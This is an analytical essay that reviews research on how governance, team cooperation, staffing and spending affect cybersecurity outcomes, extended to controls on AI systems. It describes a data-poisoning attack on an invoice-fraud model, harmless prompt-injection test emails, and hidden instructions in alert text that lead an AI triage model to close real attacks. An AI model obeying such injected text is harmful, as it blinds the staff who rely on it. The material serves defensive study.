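The study's main result is a direct effect of governance on breaches. It also tests whether this effect depends on the variety of a university's systems, but not whether governance changes how well a security control works. It therefore can't show whether a firewall stops more attacks at a centralised university. The proposed explanation suggests that it might, because a central office that installs countermeasures everywhere raises coverage. To test this, the researchers would have needed to record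 which controls each department was running.

Reporting bias is a smaller threat here than in the hospital study. A central office is more likely than scattered departments to hear about a breach, which would give centralised universities more recorded breaches, but they had fewer. According to Gandal and colleagues, the study's statistical method also addresses the timing of security decisions. However, universities were not randomly assigned to centralise, and those that managed to may have been better run in other ways.

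In an earlier version of the work, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches*, Liu, Huang and Lucas (2017) also found fewer breaches at universities that outsourced their security, after correcting for the fact that universities choose whether to outsource. A university can apparently benefit from specialists without employing them, so the advantage of centralisation may come more from expertise than from authority.

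### Complicated hospital systems

The value of central decisions at universities with varied systems fits the old computer security principle that complex systems are both easier to attack and harder to secure. Schneier and Vance (2025), in *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security*, trace this principle to a claim Schneier made about computers in 1999. Huseyin Tanriverdi and colleagues have studied American hospital systems, each of which owns several hospitals, to see whether it also applies to organisations.

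Tanriverdi, Kwon and Im (2020), in *Data Breaches in Multihospital Systems*, followed 446 hospital systems from 2009 to 2017. They found more breaches where the member hospitals had more complex software and more complex links with outsiders, such as exchanges of patient records. Systems that standardised security products across their hospitals had some protection against this.

A later version, published in 2025, distinguishes complicated hospital systems from complex ones. A complicated system has many parts that interact in planned ways. In a complex system, the parts interact in ad hoc ways, as when hospitals send each other patient data by whatever route is convenient. Complicated medical services, technology and governance were the main contributors to breaches, and ad hoc interactions made their effects worse. Systems that shared patient data through a common analytics platform had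 fewer of the breaches associated with being complicated, even though the platform adds technology.

The finding about governance is a direct effect. Elaborate governance arrangements were associated with more breaches, which should worry anyone who equates good governance with more of it. The finding about the platform is an interaction between a technology and the organisation, but the technology is for sharing data and is not a security control. Tanriverdi goes further in an interview with Gallaga, in *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure*, and says that technology reduces risk "if it is organized and governed well". The study supports this for one platform, and extending it to firewalls or filters is a guess.

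Size may account for part of the association between complicated systems and breaches. A system with more hospitals, services and software has more places where a breach can occur. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study of web-hosting companies in which the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of measures of their security explained only another 3%. Research on complexity therefore has to separate its effect from that of size.

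### When the same tools help some hospitals and not others

*The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments* (Li, Yoo and Kettinger, 2021) tested whether digitalisation changes the effect of security controls in US hospitals. Security investment reduced breaches at hospitals that had digitalised less and increased them at those that had digitalised most. Digitalisation is a technology strategy, not a form of governance, so this is evidence that an organisation's circumstances change the effect of its controls, but not that governance does.

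The result also conflicts with the usual interpretation of the hospital groups. Angst and colleagues found that hospitals with more advanced technology tended to be substantive adopters, which should have gained the most from security tools. In Li and colleagues' data, the hospitals with the most technology gained the least. The conflict mostly disappears on the log-odds scale, where extra tools also looked worse for substantive adopters in Angst and colleagues' study. Highly digitalised hospitals may be better at discovering breaches, or may have more data within an attacker's reach.

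Li and colleagues also separated breaches by insiders from breaches by outsiders. Tools that manage identities and access, such as biometric scanners, were associated with fewer internal breaches but more external ones. Antivirus software and intrusion detection were associated with fewer external breaches. At hospitals closely tied to outsourced IT networks, both kinds of tool had weaker effects on external breaches, while access tools reduced internal breaches more. A study that counts all breaches together, as Angst and colleagues' did, might therefore find no effect from a tool that reduces internal breaches but increases external ones.

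### What an equivalent study of AI controls would need to measure

Existing research on symbolic adoption of AI does not cover symbolic adoption of the controls on it. *Walking the AI Talk* (Jun, Park and Boudreau, 2025) examines how data breaches relate to "AI washing", the gap between what American companies announce about their AI and what they have implemented. A company can be honest about its AI and still adopt the controls on it symbolically. Studying that would require a record of the controls and of how staff use them.

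For each AI application, researchers would need to know whether the control is running, who last checked its settings and how long staff take to act on an alert. They should collect this information before counting incidents, so that a company's breach history can't affect whether they classify it as a symbolic adopter. Woods and Böhme found that security explains more of the variation in harm when a study uses several indicators of it, which is a reason not to rely on just one of these measures.

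Researchers would also need to measure what an attacker could gain. Choi suggests recording which data an AI system can reach, how much of the company's work it is involved in and what it may do without approval. Companies probably differ widely on these measures. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. Without these measurements, researchers could mistake wide use of AI for weak governance, as can happen in Choi's model.

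Recorded incidents would be an even poorer outcome measure for AI than for hospitals, because an injected instruction may leave no trace except in the text the model processed, and fewer than a third of the organisations in the IANS survey logged and monitored prompts. Researchers could instead send each company harmless test attacks, such as emails with a hidden instruction to write a particular word. They would know how many they had sent, so they could count separately how many the filter stopped, how many the staff noticed and how many the company reported.

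Researchers could measure the filter's effect in each company by sending the same attacks to copies of the applications with the filter switched off. They could then compare that effect between companies that adopt security substantively and those that don't. Suppose the effect varies between companies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the two groups, the researchers would need about 28 companies in each. A study of yearly breaches would need far more, because each company would supply a single yes or no instead of many test results.

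The tests would measure protection against known attacks, not harm, so researchers would still need to follow real incidents. They should record which supplier's model each application uses, since a flaw in a popular model could cause incidents at hundreds of companies at once. Counting each incident as a separate failure of governance would repeat the problem with the hospital chains.

Recruitment may be the hardest part, because companies that volunteer for test attacks are probably better run than those that refuse, which would leave few symbolic adopters to study. The Israeli survey largely avoided this problem because the law required firms to answer, and 81% did. An insurer or regulator could do the same for AI by making the tests a condition of cover or of a licence.

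## Does it matter whether data scientists and security staff work together?

Breach studies treat each hospital or company as a single unit, but at least two groups of staff usually look after an AI system. Data scientists know what data a model was trained on, and security staff know who has been on the network. The argument for aligning the two teams is that some attacks, such as data poisoning, can be detected only by combining what both groups know.

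### A poisoned training set

Suppose one of the invented company's ten applications is a model that flags fraudulent invoices. Contractors label past invoices as genuine or fraudulent, and the data scientists retrain the model on those labels every month. An attacker steals a contractor's password, logs in one night and changes 400 labels from "fraudulent" to "genuine", all on invoices that ask for payment into new accounts at one bank. After the next retraining, the model no longer flags such invoices, and the attacker starts sending them.

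The data scientists can see an apparent fall in fraud involving that bank, which could be a real change, a correction or a new labelling rule. The security staff can see that a contractor logged in at an odd hour and edited many records, which contractors sometimes do. Neither observation alone shows an attack.

The two signals are much more informative together. Suppose that in a normal year the data scientists notice 25 unexplained shifts in the labels and the security staff notice 50 odd logins, all harmless. Checking everything would take 75 investigations a year. If shifts and odd logins are unrelated, they will fall on the same day only about 3.4 times a year (25 × 50 ÷ 365). The attack produces both on the same day, so staff who investigate only those coincidences would catch it, with three or four false alarms a year.

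This works only if the data scientists can date a change to the day. An engineer interviewed for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) described comparing current data with data from a month earlier. The example averages four odd logins a month, so nearly every monthly shift in the data would coincide with at least one, and matching shifts to logins would filter out almost nothing. The company therefore needs a data store that records who changed each label and when. Software can then match those changes to the logins without a meeting. This supports the case for putting technical design first, although somebody who understands both records still has to ask for the feature.

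### Four handovers that can fail

The company's first chance to stop the attack comes during threat modelling, when staff list the ways someone could harm a planned system. The data scientists have to tell the security staff that the label table influences which invoices the company pays, or they will protect it like any other table. People who handle data can also fail to share information with each other. Some of the data scientists in Mink and colleagues' study did not know how their coworkers collected or processed the data they used, and a data engineer knew little about the models his or her data would feed. Several participants considered their data safe because it was internal, without knowing whether anyone protected it.

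At deployment, the data scientists test the retrained model. If the test invoices come from the same table, their labels are wrong in the same way and the model passes. The security staff would have to contribute their knowledge of the attack, for instance by asking for test labels that contractors cannot edit. Only one of the 21 people in Mink and colleagues' study had tested a model for attacks of this kind before release. Another participant promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model. This is a good way to find confusing inputs, but it would probably miss a change that affects one bank.

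During monitoring, the people who see the label shift have to tell the people who can see the logins, or vice versa. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers send important events from machine learning systems to the tool where security staff already collect their other logs. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks.

The last handover happens during incident response. Suppose the security staff discover the stolen password, reset it and close the case. The model has already learned from the false labels and will keep approving the attacker's invoices. To repair it, the data scientists need to know which labels the attacker changed, and the security staff need to know which models were trained on them. Siva Kumar and colleagues list response plans, forensics and repair among the things organisations lacked for machine learning systems.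 Another handover can make up for a failure in one of the first three, since a test at deployment may catch what threat modelling missed, but none can make up for a failure in this one.

Security staff's records don't help with poisoning that involves no intrusion. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) quotes a respondent whose partner company's employees labelled training data. The employees felt threatened by automation and used their legitimate access to stall or sabotage the work. An attacker can also plant false data on public websites and wait for companies to collect it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), at least 42% of the practitioners who said outsiders could not access their training data took some of it from public sources.

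Data scientists who see only the data could easily make the opposite mistake and take a fault for an attack. Another respondent to the 2022 survey described a malware detector that got worse after one family of malware flooded its training data. It looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

### What practitioners said from 2020 to 2023

The early interview studies suggest that all four handovers often failed. Of the 25 organisations that gave Siva Kumar and colleagues a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The organisations most often named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most. Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were secure because large companies such as Google and Facebook had released them.

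Three years later, some of Mink and colleagues' interviewees made a similar assumption about their own security teams. A data scientist who managed a team in banking felt "covered" because the security team would be the first line of defence. But clients could query the bank's models, and a dishonest client may be able to extract training data that way without breaking in. When asked who was responsible for protecting models, other interviewees named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff or the company's owner. These studies make it plausible that security analysts and data scientists in the same company each rely on the other, but they don't show it, because the analysts and data scientists studied worked at different organisations.

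For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems and the possible threats. The practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. One might start a sentence about fooling a model and end it talking about cryptographic keys. However, they thought about whole workflows, while most academic researchers studied single models. Thinking about the whole workflow helps in the poisoning case, in which the attacker enters through the data and the damage appears in payments.

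Mink and colleagues found much less of this overview. Teams were isolated from security staff and from one another. Company size may explain the difference, since everyone in Bieringer and colleagues' sample worked at a company with fewer than 200 employees, where one person can know most of the system. If size is the reason, isolation is partly a side effect of growth, and data scientists and security staff at a small company may be well aligned without any deliberate effort.

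Mink and colleagues recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing website Upwork and interviewed them for 80 minutes on average. Freelancers probably see less of a client's security team than permanent staff do, so the sample may overstate how isolated data scientists are from security staff. The study also didn't interview security staff. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed both groups. Of their 28 organisations, 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, which makes the lack of tools more striking.

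These interviews can't show whether cooperation makes controls work better, because only one of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had ever implemented a defence against attacks on machine learning. The separation between data scientists and security staff may have kept companies from adopting defences, but the companies also lacked time, money and ready-made tools. Several interviewees said they would look for a defence in the libraries or cloud services they already used, so a supplier could have helped them by building one in, without any change in how their teams worked.

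### The 2026 study of industry and academia

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is more recent but adds less than its date suggests. It reports a survey of 12 professionals recruited through a university alumni network and at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. If the survey took place soon after the conference, the answers are about as old as Mink and colleagues' interviews.

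Kakkad and colleagues found that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. This fits the idea that the two groups notice different things, but the statistical evidence is weak. Work experience in security was just significant (p = 0.035) and work experience in machine learning just missed significance (p = 0.056), so the two results hardly differ. The researchers also ran six such tests on 12 people. After a standard correction for multiple tests, neither security result would be significant, and only the result for a background in privacy would remain.

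They also gave 15 students two hacking exercises. In one, the students fed false examples to a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified a product. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. An exercise like this might help data scientists see the connection, but 10 of the 15 students already specialised in information security, so they were easier to convince than data scientists would be.

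The surveys of security leaders and breached organisations discussed earlier are better evidence of recent practice. In 2020, three of the 25 organisations in Siva Kumar and colleagues' study said they secured their machine learning systems. By 2026, about 29% of the organisations in the IANS survey had run adversarial tests on their AI systems. The questions differ, but testing has probably become more common. Cooperation may not have increased as much. In IBM's survey, only 19% of organisations coordinated their governance and security teams, though the question did not mention data scientists.

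### Surveys that found little effect

Two larger surveys give reasons to doubt that organisation matters much. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for their 2022 paper. They found that neither an organisation's industry, nor its size, nor the maturity of its AI work predicted how often someone had got around its AI systems.

However, the test had little chance of finding an effect. Only 24 respondents had seen any such incident, and only five described one that was recognisably an attack on machine learning. In two of those five cases, the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. If the sample had been split into two equal groups, the difference between them would have had to be about 18 percentage points, such as 8% against 26%, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Organisations that monitor their systems well may also report more incidents, which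 could hide any benefit, as can happen in breach records. The survey also did not ask how well teams worked together, so its result isn't direct evidence against alignment between teams.

Grosse and colleagues found that the number of protective measures, including documentation and incident response plans, rose with past incidents, expected risk and the maturity of an organisation's AI work. This links organisation to how much protection companies adopt, but not to how well it works.

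The later survey, of 271 practitioners in 2023, is a more direct challenge. Respondents answered questions about their own knowledge and about who could access their company's data and models. Grosse and colleagues found no correlation between knowledge of security or AI security and any of the eight practices they examined, such as restricting access to training data or limiting how many queries an outsider could send. Respondents who knew more about AI in general did tend to use less public data, with correlations of about −0.23, and so did those at companies with more mature AI work. The researchers conclude that security is not the main influence on these practices.

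The study used a very strict threshold of p < 0.0009 because it involved 56 tests. With roughly 200 complete answers, it would have missed a true correlation of 0.2 about two times in three, so security knowledge could still have modest effects. Some of the practices are also business decisions. For example, a company that sells access to a model has to let outsiders send queries, whatever its staff know about security.

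Even a precise estimate that individual knowledge has no effect would be compatible with the argument for joint work. The survey measured what each respondent knew but not whether they could influence anyone else. In the poisoning case, a data scientist who understands the attack still can't see the contractor's logins. If companies isolate their experts, individual knowledge should make little difference, and connecting the experts should make more. But the same result would also fit the view that these practices depend on the product and that better cooperation would not change them. A survey would have to measure cooperation as well as knowledge to separate the two explanations.

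### What happens when auditors and security staff get on

The closest study that measured outcomes looked at a different pair of teams, internal auditors and information security staff. Internal auditors check on management's behalf whether a company's controls work, and information security staff are among the people they check. *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018) found that a better relationship between the two teams led to more reported weaknesses in internal controls, more reported cases of staff breaking the rules, more security incidents detected before they caused serious harm, and more detected afterwards.

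All four counts probably went up because people who trust each other find and report more, rather than because security got worse. The increase in reported weaknesses supports this, because a weakness is counted only if somebody looks for it and is willing to report it. Detecting more incidents before they do harm is also useful. The increase in incidents detected after harm is harder to interpret, since a company that catches attacks earlier should have fewer harmful ones to find.

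Recorded incidents can rise while harm falls, as in the earlier hospital example. The invented figures below compare that situation with one where recorded incidents rise because there are more attacks.

| Incidents per year | Poor relationship | Good relationship, better detection | Good relationship, more attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Detected before harm | 20 | 40 | 40 |
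| Causing harm | 80 | 60 | 160 |
| Detected after harm | 16 | 30 | 32 |

In the second column of figures, staff catch 40% of incidents in time instead of 20%, and later discover half of the harmful ones instead of a fifth. In the third, they detect incidents at the same rates as under the poor relationship, but face twice as many. The records are almost the same, with 40 incidents caught in time in both columns and 30 or 32 discovered later, yet there are 60 harmful incidents in the second column and 160 in the third. A good relationship is unlikely to double the number of attacks, though frequent attacks could bring auditors and security staff closer together. Better detection is the more plausible explanation of Steinbart and colleagues' result, but the four counts can't prove it.

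*Internal Audit’s Contribution to the Effectiveness of Information Security (Part 1)* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier survey of security professionals' impressions by the same researchers. Respondents who rated the relationship more highly also gave more favourable accounts of the three-year trend in harmful incidents, audit findings and overall security. In the other study, a good relationship went with more detected incidents. Both findings could be true if harm fell while detection improved. But in the 2014 survey the same people rated both the relationship and the trends, so general contentment could explain the result, just as confidence could explain the low risk ratings given by CISOs with mature programmes.

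The same caution applies to Mitskinis, Antonakis and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 114 employees of Greek banks and found that collaboration between auditors and security managers was associated with better protection of information. It also applies to the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Natural Allies*. In its 2025 survey, 75% of 392 respondents called audit's relationship with information security effective or very effective. The survey covered the audit profession, and security staff might have answered differently.

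Even the 2018 counts are only indirect evidence about data scientists, because auditors inspect security staff, while data scientists build things that security staff need to protect. Steinbart and colleagues also did not test whether a good relationship makes a particular control stop more attacks. Their result does make the monitoring step in the poisoning case more believable, because it suggests that two groups on good terms find problems that would otherwise stay hidden.

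### Three ways to arrange joint work

If a company forms a *joint team* of data scientists and security staff, the label shift and the odd login in the poisoning case would reach the same people. At some of Siva Kumar and colleagues' smaller organisations, one team or even one person already did both jobs, but the researchers did not check whether those organisations were safer. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees, at a defence contractor, worked with experts in both fields. That team took attacks seriously enough to warn its data suppliers, some of whom had only read about them. The interviewee thought that three or four such experts, with the necessary resources, would cost millions of dollars a year. One of Kakkad and colleagues' professionals recommended a cheaper option, an occasional exercise in which security staff and AI developers attack a system together. None of these accounts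 is evidence about whether working together makes systems safer.

There is more evidence for *placing security specialists in development teams*, though it comes from ordinary software. In January 2002, after a computer worm exploited a flaw in its web server, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. Its standard process for secure development grew out of that work. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, report that 45% fewer vulnerabilities were discovered in Windows Vista than in Windows XP, and 91% fewer in SQL Server 2005 than in the 2000 version. It isn't possible to tell how much the pairing contributed, because these figures compare different products over time and the new process also included tools, training and coding rules. Mink and colleagues cite a survey of app developers in which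 having a security expert involved was a key factor in more frequent security updates. Fewer than a quarter of those developers had access to a security expert.

Mink and colleagues similarly recommend security advocates within machine learning teams. An advocate could explain during threat modelling why the label table needs protection and could ask for test labels that contractors can't edit. But an advocate on the data science team may stop following the network logs, so the company would still need a way to match the two records.

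With *central review*, a separate group examines every team's systems. Universities with centralised IT decisions had lower breach rates, which gives some support to this approach, although their central offices chose and ran systems rather than only reviewing them. The weakness of central review is that the reviewers don't work closely with the teams. One security chief in the 2014 research got on well with the internal auditors, but they had little technical knowledge and mostly examined things like payroll and travel claims. A review before launch would also miss the poisoned labels, because the attacker changes them after launch, between monthly retrainings.

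### When reviewers get too close

Keeping security staff separate from data scientists also has an advantage. The specialist who helped the data scientists choose their tests would find it awkward to report later that those tests missed the poisoning, especially if the data scientists were friends or their manager decided the specialist's pay. Steinbart and colleagues warn auditors who build good relationships not to endanger their objectivity and independence. If a reviewer starts to overlook problems, the number of reported weaknesses will fall, and managers may mistake this for better security.

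Too much distance between auditors and IT staff also hides problems. A manager in the same research described the two groups elsewhere as playing "a game of cat and mouse", with auditors trying to catch mistakes and IT staff trying to conceal them. Interviewees preferred auditors who behaved like advisers, but in the survey that followed, whether respondents saw auditors as advisers or as police made no significant difference to the relationship. Relationships were better where auditors knew more about security and reviewed it more often, and a company can arrange both without asking its auditors to be less strict.

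In the 2018 results, better relationships between audit and security went with more reported weaknesses, which suggests that closeness did not usually silence the auditors. This is an average, so the two groups may still have become too friendly at a few companies. Steinbart and colleagues also found that the relationship was better where the CISO did not report to the head of IT, so formal independence and good cooperation can go together.

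A company can therefore separate the people who help from the people who test. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a division in which developers work out how much damage an attack could do and an independent red team tries to carry it out. In the invented company, a specialist could work with the data scientists every day, while a tester who reports to somebody else changes a few labels each quarter without warning. The tester would see whether anyone notices, whether the people who hold the login records are told, and how long it takes to restore the labels and retrain the model.

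## Do more money and staff make controls work better?

Extra money helps most when a company spends it on whichever resource is scarcest, which may be skilled staff or their time rather than tools. A company can buy a detector for its AI applications in a week, but it may need months to find people who can set it up and judge what it reports. Those people then need enough time to read the reports and act on them.

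### Six hundred alerts a day

Suppose the invented company's detector flags 95% of attacks and produces 600 alerts a day, many of them for harmless events. Staff have time to review 300 alerts, chosen at random, and they recognise every attack they review. They therefore catch half of the flagged attacks, or 47.5% of all attacks.

| Change | Attacks that staff catch |
|---|---|
| None | 47.5% |
| A detector that flags 99% of attacks | 49.5% |
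| Enough staff to review all 600 alerts | 95% |
| Both | 99% |

The better detector adds 2 percentage points with the present staff and 4 points with enough staff to review everything, so its effect depends on staffing. The 49.5% catch rate holds only if the new detector produces no more alerts than the old one. If it produced 660 alerts, staff would catch 45%, less than with the old detector.

A modest rise in staffing can help as much as the upgrade. A survey reported by Business Wire (2026) found that 90% of organisations had raised their security budgets in 2026, by 5.6% on average. If the company increased its reviewing hours by the same 5.6%, staff would catch 50.2% of attacks.

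The reviewers' skill matters as well as their hours. If they recognise only 80% of the attacks they look at, they catch 38% of all attacks. If they rushed through all 600 alerts in the same working day and this halved their recognition rate to 40%, they would still catch 38%.

### Ranking alerts and automating the review

Better technology can also make up for a shortage of staff. Suppose software ranks the alerts by risk and puts 80% of the flagged attacks in the top 300. Staff who review those 300 catch 76% of all attacks without working any longer. Hiring enough people to review every alert would then raise the catch rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 47.5 without the ranking.

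Random review can, however, catch attacks that the ranking software always puts near the bottom, which staff who review only the top alerts would never see. If an attacker repeats such an attack every day, random review has a 96% chance of catching it within five days, assuming each day's result is independent. Staff who use the ranking could guard against these attacks by reviewing the top 270 alerts and 30 chosen at random from the rest, which would give them a 93% chance of catching the repeated attack within a month.

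A language model could also close alerts without a person seeing them. If it closed 300 alerts a day, including 10% of the flagged attacks, staff could review all the others and would catch 85.5% of attacks. A more cautious model might close only 100 alerts and wrongly close 1% of the flagged attacks. But staff would have 500 alerts to review and time for only 300, so they would catch 56% of attacks. The more cautious model helps only if the company has enough staff to review the alerts it leaves open.

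The attacker may also be able to influence the model, because alerts often contain text from emails or web requests. If instructions hidden in that text led the model to close 60% of the flagged attacks, staff would catch 38%, which is worse than choosing alerts at random.

### What security operations staff think of language models

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. All worked in security operations centres, where staff monitor networks and respond to alerts, and all had used language models. Most valued the models for routine writing and summarising but did not want them to make core security decisions.

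Time spent on routine writing can reduce the number of attacks staff catch. One engineer said that analysts spent significant time filling in report templates, and later told the researchers that their centre now used a language model to draft the text. If reports take up a fifth of the reviewers' day in the invented company, having a model write them would let staff review 375 alerts instead of 300 and catch 59% of attacks, even if the model judged no alerts itself.

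The interviewees mostly blamed poor results on their own centres. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because nobody had given it information about the company's normal routines. An engineer said that many customers had bought security products and then configured them badly or never switched them on. These accounts fit the joint view, since the same model would do better in a centre with orderly data. Thurner and colleagues warn that the interviewees, who were experts in security and not in language models, may have misjudged the causes.

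Almost all the interviewees rated over-reliance the greatest risk. They thought tired or hurried analysts would accept a model's answer as a shortcut, and a few admitted they did not always check. One manager expected staff to skip a review because the model had been right so far, and then to keep skipping it. A shortage of time therefore makes automation attractive but also makes staff less likely to check its output. Some interviewees added that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, although others considered the models most useful to junior staff. A company that replaces experienced analysts with juniors and a model may save money but lose the people who would notice the model's errors.

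Managers were keener on automation than analysts. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees already used a language model to triage alerts about accounts that logged in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. The study did not measure how many attacks such systems catch or miss. The interviews began in January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the complaints about weak models are probably more outdated than those about disorderly data.

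### The Gordon and Loeb model

How much should a company spend on security in total? Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed a model that people still use. Let v be the probability of a breach before any new spending, L the loss from a breach and z the new spending. (Gordon and Loeb also include the probability of an attack, which is set to 1 here for simplicity.) S(z, v) is the probability of a breach after the spending. The company should choose z to maximise its net benefit:

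net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

They assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. As in Choi's model, the company should stop when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. They then study two families of functions for S, in which α and β represent how much the spending achieves:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β or S = v^(αz + 1)

For both, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss vL. With a 30% breach probability and a $5 million loss, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the best amount is less than about $0.55 million.

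This is a ceiling and not a recommended budget. In the first family with β = 1, the best spending is (√(αvL) − 1)/α, which never exceeds a quarter of the expected loss, or $375,000 in the example. Organisational quality could enter the model through α, because a well-run company presumably gets more protection from each dollar:

| αvL | Best spending | Breach probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
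| 1 | $0 | 30% |
| 4 | $375,000 | 15% |
| 16 | $281,000 | 7.5% |

A company whose security spending would barely reduce its risk should spend nothing, and the most effective company spends less than a moderately effective one because it needs less. All three budgets are sensible, but a researcher who compared them with the companies' breaches would find no simple relationship, even though money reduces risk wherever a company spends it.

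The second family implies that some systems are so exposed that protecting them costs more than it saves. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the initial breach probability is between about 10% and 70%. An email assistant that nearly any injected instruction can fool might be such a system. If so, the company would do better to remove the assistant's access to invoices than to keep buying filters for it.

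### When the 37% limit fails

Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has basic security and can add to it in small amounts. Suppose instead that the company must first pay $300,000 for a monitoring platform before the $375,000 in the example achieves anything. The total of $675,000 is 45% of the expected loss, but it is still worth paying because it prevents $750,000 of that loss.

The limit also depends on the shape of S. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical condition, Willemson found others that justify spending nearly 100%. This can happen when each dollar removes almost the same amount of risk until none is left, so further spending remains worthwhile almost to the end. Nobody has established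 which shape describes real AI controls.

The model excludes losses too large for the company to survive and losses that fall on others. If a breach would also cost customers $5 million, a company that follows the model exactly may still spend too little from society's point of view.

Active Cyber (2026) still describes the model as a benchmark for planning security investment. However, the model's results are only as accurate as the estimate of expected loss, and companies have little data for estimating the chance of an AI breach. If the true probability in the example could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the limit could range from $184,000 to $920,000.

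### Spending before or after a breach

In Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Eric Johnson argues against waiting to see which attacks occur before spending much on security, because an organisation learns about itself by looking for weaknesses in advance. He says some security experts advise companies to wait because threats keep changing and early spending may go on dangers that never materialise.

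Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, tested this on 2,386 American healthcare organisations, using data from 2005 to 2009. They classed spending before a breach as proactive and spending in response to one as reactive. They used a hazard model to estimate how much each factor multiplied the rate of breaches, so a ratio below 1 means fewer breaches.

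| Factor | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Proactive spending, per unit | 0.960 |
| Reactive spending, per unit | 0.998 |
| Further effect on proactive spending of a legal requirement | 1.032 |
| Bed size, per unit | 4.82 |
| Academic institution | 2.22 |

Each unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4% lower breach rate, while reactive spending made no detectable difference. Where a legal requirement applied, the benefit of proactive spending nearly disappeared (0.960 × 1.032 = 0.991). Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary spending achieves more than spending under outside pressure. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* suggests this is because an organisation trying to satisfy a mandate may not analyse its own threats. This would be moderation, because the motive for buying a control would change what the control achieves.

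The statistics are less decisive than that conclusion suggests. If proactive and reactive spending had equal true effects, a gap as large as the one reported would still arise by chance about 8% of the time, based on the published standard errors. The result for legal requirements is similarly borderline, at about 6%.

The comparison is also flawed because an organisation can spend reactively only after a breach, so the reactive group consists of organisations that attackers have already got into. They may be easier or more attractive targets however they spend their money. Kwon and Johnson correct for self-selection, but the correction does not seem to remove the whole difference. In another version of their model, without a legal requirement, proactive organisations had a breach rate 94% lower than reactive ones, which is hard to attribute to a few firewalls and antivirus programs.

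The spending figures are also estimates, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the security controls each organisation had by average market prices and by the organisation's size. The study therefore provides little evidence about spending on staff, or about whether anyone had time to read an intrusion detector's reports.

*Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* uses a simulation to suggest that companies which wait for incidents before investing are slow to build up their ability to respond and get stuck not knowing their own risks. In the alert example, a company might get stuck because staff who review half the alerts miss more than half of the attacks, so their manager sees few incidents and has no reason to hire more reviewers.

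Another study by Johnson and Kwon is more directly relevant to the joint view. Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* quotes their finding that organisations that regularly update a security plan "get far more from their security investments". A plan costs little compared with the controls, so if the finding is right, some companies could improve their protection without a larger budget. But well-run organisations are more likely to keep a plan up to date, and they may get more from their money for other reasons.

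### AI security spending in 2026

AI is now the main reason for new security spending, although budgets are largely flat, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026). Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals for their AI Security Decisions Report. Respondents most often secured AI with general tools and processes they already had, and least often with AI-specific products (Zeltser, *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, 2026).

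Reusing old tools saves money and needs no new skills, but it may leave gaps. The least protected parts were the ones AI agents rely on: the software that connects a model to its tools, the data that flows through the agent, and the credentials it acts with. Respondents worried most about the data and the credentials, so the gaps there were not due to a lack of awareness.

The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions in fewer than half of the surveyed organisations, and one respondent in eight said their organisation had not yet settled who was accountable. Respondents without a settled owner were about twice as likely to report having no dedicated control for any AI system as those whose CISO was accountable. Zeltser infers that many of these organisations have not made a deliberate decision about AI security. Naming an owner costs almost nothing,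 so it would be worth doing if it caused companies to adopt controls. But the group without an owner contained only about 40 people, and some of their companies may have lacked both an owner and controls because they had just begun to use AI. The respondents also selected themselves, since SANS Institute (2026) announced the survey with an open call to security professionals.

Few organisations seem to have practised stopping an AI system quickly. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields, and 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Delay could make an incident much worse. For example, an attacker who copies 100 customer records a minute through a hijacked assistant would have 6,000 after one hour and 48,000 after eight.

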